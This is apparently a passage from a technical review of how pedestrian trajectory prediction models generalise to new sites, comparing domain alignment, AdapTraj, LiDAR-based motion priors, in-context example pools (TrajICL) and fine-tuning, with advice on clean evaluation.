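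Dong and colleagues trained the network on the Stanford recordings and on the movements of professional basketball players, then tested it on ETH/UCY. They also trained it on ETH/UCY itself, which makes it possible to calculate the transfer gap. The table gives best-of-20 ADE in metres.

| Network | Trained on ETH/UCY | Trained on Stanford and basketball | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
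| SGCN | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| SocialVAE | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Graph-TERN | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Recurrent Aligned Network | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

A gap of 2 cm is very small. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the networks in the middle column trained on the other four ETH/UCY scenes, not on the test scene. On Stanford, after training on ETH/UCY and basketball, the network had an ADE of 10.97 pixels. That is a third lower than the 16.28 pixels of varied constant velocity in Zhao and colleagues' test, and also lower than TrajEvo's 12.59.

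Alignment explains only a small part of this success. Without it, the network's ADE on ETH/UCY was 0.26 m, already well below Graph-TERN's 0.36 m, and alignment lowered it by another 3 cm. The choice of distance between datasets mattered more. When Dong and colleagues replaced a simple squared distance with maximum mean discrepancy, the ADE rose to 0.32 m, which was worse than with no alignment. They made these comparisons on the test set, ETH/UCY.

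Adding more places can also make forecasts worse, a problem called negative transfer. When Qian and colleagues tested two earlier methods on Stanford, adding a second and then a third source dataset raised the ADE of one from 1.48 m to 1.57 m and then 1.77 m, and that of the other from 1.56 m to 1.85 m and then 1.89 m. In their own method, AdapTraj, one part of the network learns features shared by all the source datasets, and several smaller parts each learn the features particular to one dataset. During training, the method sometimes hides which dataset a track came from, so the network has to combine what the smaller parts have learned, as it must at a new site.

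Qian and colleagues added AdapTraj to two existing networks, PECNet and LBEBM. They tested the networks on each of four datasets in turn, after training on the other three. L-CAS is an indoor dataset that includes running children and people with trolleys, and SYI has long tracks of crowds. The table gives ADE in metres.

| Target | PECNet | PECNet with AdapTraj | LBEBM | LBEBM with AdapTraj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
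| Stanford | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| ETH/UCY | 0.426 | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.278 |
| L-CAS | 0.282 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.237 |
| SYI | 1.113 | 1.067 | 1.319 | 1.026 |
| Average | 0.692 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.589 |

The average fell by 4% for PECNet and 15% for LBEBM, and about 70% of LBEBM's improvement came from SYI alone. AdapTraj hardly narrowed the transfer gap on Stanford. PECNet's ADE was 0.592 m when trained there, so AdapTraj reduced its gap from 0.36 m to 0.32 m. All four Stanford errors in the table are higher than the 0.69 m that Monti and colleagues measured for constant velocity on their version of the tracks.

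When a developer adds training data from new places, the choice of places may matter more than the number. Plain PECNet trained on ETH/UCY had an ADE of 1.20 m on Stanford. The ADE was 1.24 m after Qian and colleagues added L-CAS to the training data, and it fell to 0.95 m when they also added SYI. People move slowly in L-CAS and fast in SYI, so SYI probably supplied speeds that the other two datasets lacked.

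### What basketball can show

Dong and colleagues also used basketball as the target. After training on ETH/UCY and Stanford, their network had an ADE of 1.28 m on the players, compared with 2.11 m for SocialVAE, the next best. This shows that the network predicts sharp turns and sudden changes of speed better than the others. The result is weak evidence about pedestrians in another country or venue, because players try to block each other, follow a ball and all use the same court, while pedestrians mostly try to keep out of each other's way. The test can't show whether a model will work where people pass on a different side or follow more closely in a queue.

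Basketball may still be useful as training data because it contains many close encounters that campus recordings lack. But Dong and colleagues report no ETH/UCY result for a network trained on Stanford alone, so we don't know how much the basketball data contributed to the 0.23 m. Basketball was better suited to the *OmniTraj* test, which only concerned frame rate.

### Predicting typical motion from the shape of a place

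A robot at an unfamiliar site can at least scan the walls and obstacles. In *EgoNeMo* (September 2026), Sawada, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict typical pedestrian motion from a single scan with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The network gives a probability distribution over walking speeds and directions for any point in the 20 m by 20 m area around the robot. The robot could then forecast that someone will follow a corridor round a corner before it has recorded anyone doing so.

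They scored these distributions with negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. At locations absent from the training data, EgoNeMo scored 1.42, and an extended version of an older method that uses a flat map of obstacles scored 1.53. EgoNeMo therefore gave the observed motion about 12% more probability density on average. On a second dataset, with public roads and crossings, EgoNeMo scored 1.24 and the older method 1.34. At three locations that overlapped with the training data, the older method did better, at 1.01 against 1.29. Sawada and colleagues' approach addresses differences in layout, but a scan of the walls can't show how closely people follow each other or on which side they pass.

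### Giving the model examples from the new site

When complete paths from the new site are available, the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on those paths. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025), in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, propose an alternative that doesn't change the model. Their system, TrajICL, keeps a pool of past paths from the site and gives the model the most relevant ones along with each new track. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt in a similar way.

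To make a forecast, the system follows these steps:

1. Compare the new person's observed track with the observed part of every path in the pool. The similarity score combines how close the positions are and how alike the velocities are.
2. Give the network the best matches, including where those people went next, and make a first set of forecasts.
3. Search the pool again, this time for paths that resemble both the observed track and one of the forecasts.
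4. Make the final forecasts with the new matches.

The second search helps because two people can approach a junction in the same way and leave it in different directions. It reduced the final error by 7 to 9% on the four datasets tested.

Fujii and colleagues trained TrajICL to use examples, using computer-generated video of 424 scenes, and then tested it on datasets absent from its training. At each site, the earliest 80% of people formed the pool of examples and the remaining 20% were the test set. The table gives best-of-20 ADE / FDE for TrajICL and for two versions of its base network, one without adaptation and one fully fine-tuned on the same pool.

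| Dataset | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | TrajICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY (m) | 0.28 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.37 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| Stanford (pixels) | 10.2 / 18.9 | 7.96 / 13.6 | 8.40 / 14.8 |
| WildTrack (pixels) | 24.7 / 36.3 | 22.9 / 34.5 | 21.1 / 28.3 |
| JRDB, filmed from a robot (m) | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.21 |
| JTA, a virtual world (m) | 1.18 / 1.97 | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.85 |

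TrajICL improved on the unadapted network everywhere, but full fine-tuning was better on four of the five datasets. (The paper's text counts Stanford among TrajICL's wins on final error, which its own table contradicts.)

TrajICL's main advantage is with small pools. The smallest pool tested was 10% of the full one according to the paper's table, or 5% according to its text, which would be roughly 4 to 8% of the people at each site. On Stanford, full fine-tuning with so little data raised the ADE from 10.2 to 10.6 pixels, while TrajICL lowered it to 9.76. With the small pool, TrajICL kept about 95% of its full-pool improvement on JTA but only a quarter on Stanford. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a fixed number of examples and should enlarge the pool until the error on separate test people stops falling. Giving the network more examples per forecast also helps only up to a point, and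 it makes each forecast slower.

The examples have to be relevant. On WildTrack, randomly chosen paths gave an FDE of 35.5 pixels, compared with 28.3 for selected ones. The selection compares only the path of the person being forecast, not those of people nearby, so it should be good at finding others who walked round the same tree or took the same escalator. But for someone about to meet another person head-on, it may pick examples of people who walked there alone, and the system could easily miss a local custom of stepping left.

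### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main results with a constant-velocity baseline. The papers' main results don't include this baseline, so its figures come from Zhao and colleagues, who used 20 varied forecasts. The exception is Stanford, where the figures come from Monti and colleagues, who used a single forecast. The last column shows what the papers report about accuracy in a setting included in the training data.

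| Remedy | Data from the new site | ADE (m) | Constant velocity (m) | Accuracy in a familiar setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable GNN | Observed positions | 0.96, 20 pairs | 0.47 | – |
| Motion prior with added paths | None | 0.40, 20 pairs | 0.47 | – |
| Recurrent Aligned Network | None | 0.23, ETH/UCY | 0.47 | 0.20 on ETH/UCY after adding Stanford, 0.21 before |
| PECNet with AdapTraj | None | 0.91, Stanford | 0.69 | 0.585 on Stanford, 0.592 without AdapTraj |
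| TrajICL | Complete paths | 0.23, ETH/UCY | 0.47 | Network unchanged |
| Full fine-tuning | Complete paths | 0.21, ETH/UCY | 0.47 | – |

The differences from constant velocity are only approximate. Schöller and colleagues measured an error of 0.28 m for varied constant velocity on ETH/UCY, and using that figure reduces the lead of the Recurrent Aligned Network and TrajICL from 24 cm to 5 cm. The rows also differ in their training data and test people, so the ranking of the remedies is uncertain.

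A developer can sensibly start with a motion prior, which needs no new data and limits how large forecast errors can get when walking speeds change. If the developer can record complete paths, TrajICL suits a small sample and fine-tuning suits a large one. Alignment is harder to justify because its benefit depends on settings that are hard to choose well without complete paths, and a developer who has those paths can put them to better use.

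Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned in the source setting. This is harmless if the company keeps the original model for the old site. If one model serves a whole fleet of robots, the evaluator needs to retest it at the old sites. Too much alignment carries a similar risk. Dong and colleagues note that better generalisation can reduce accuracy in the source setting, and they recommend a smaller alignment weight when the new site resembles the old one. TrajICL avoids the problem because its weights stay fixed and the developer can swap the pool instead.

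### Testing the adapted model

Adapting a model uses data that the evaluator could otherwise use for testing. With twelve pilot sessions, the developer might adapt the model on six, choose settings such as λ on two and keep four for the final test. The evaluator should also run the original model and constant velocity on those four sessions to see whether the adaptation helped. Any error radius also needs recalculating, because it came from the original model's errors.

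A pool of examples counts as adaptation data even though the model isn't trained on it. If overlapping windows from the same person are in both the pool and the test set, the best match for a test window will often be the window that starts one step earlier, which contains 11 of the 12 positions the model has to forecast. Fujii and colleagues avoided this by assigning each person to either the pool or the test set. But everyone in the test set came from the same recordings as the pool, so testing on recordings from a different day would be stricter.

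Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the evaluator must test the adapted model again on people whose tracks the developer did not use to adapt it, choose its settings or fill its pool.
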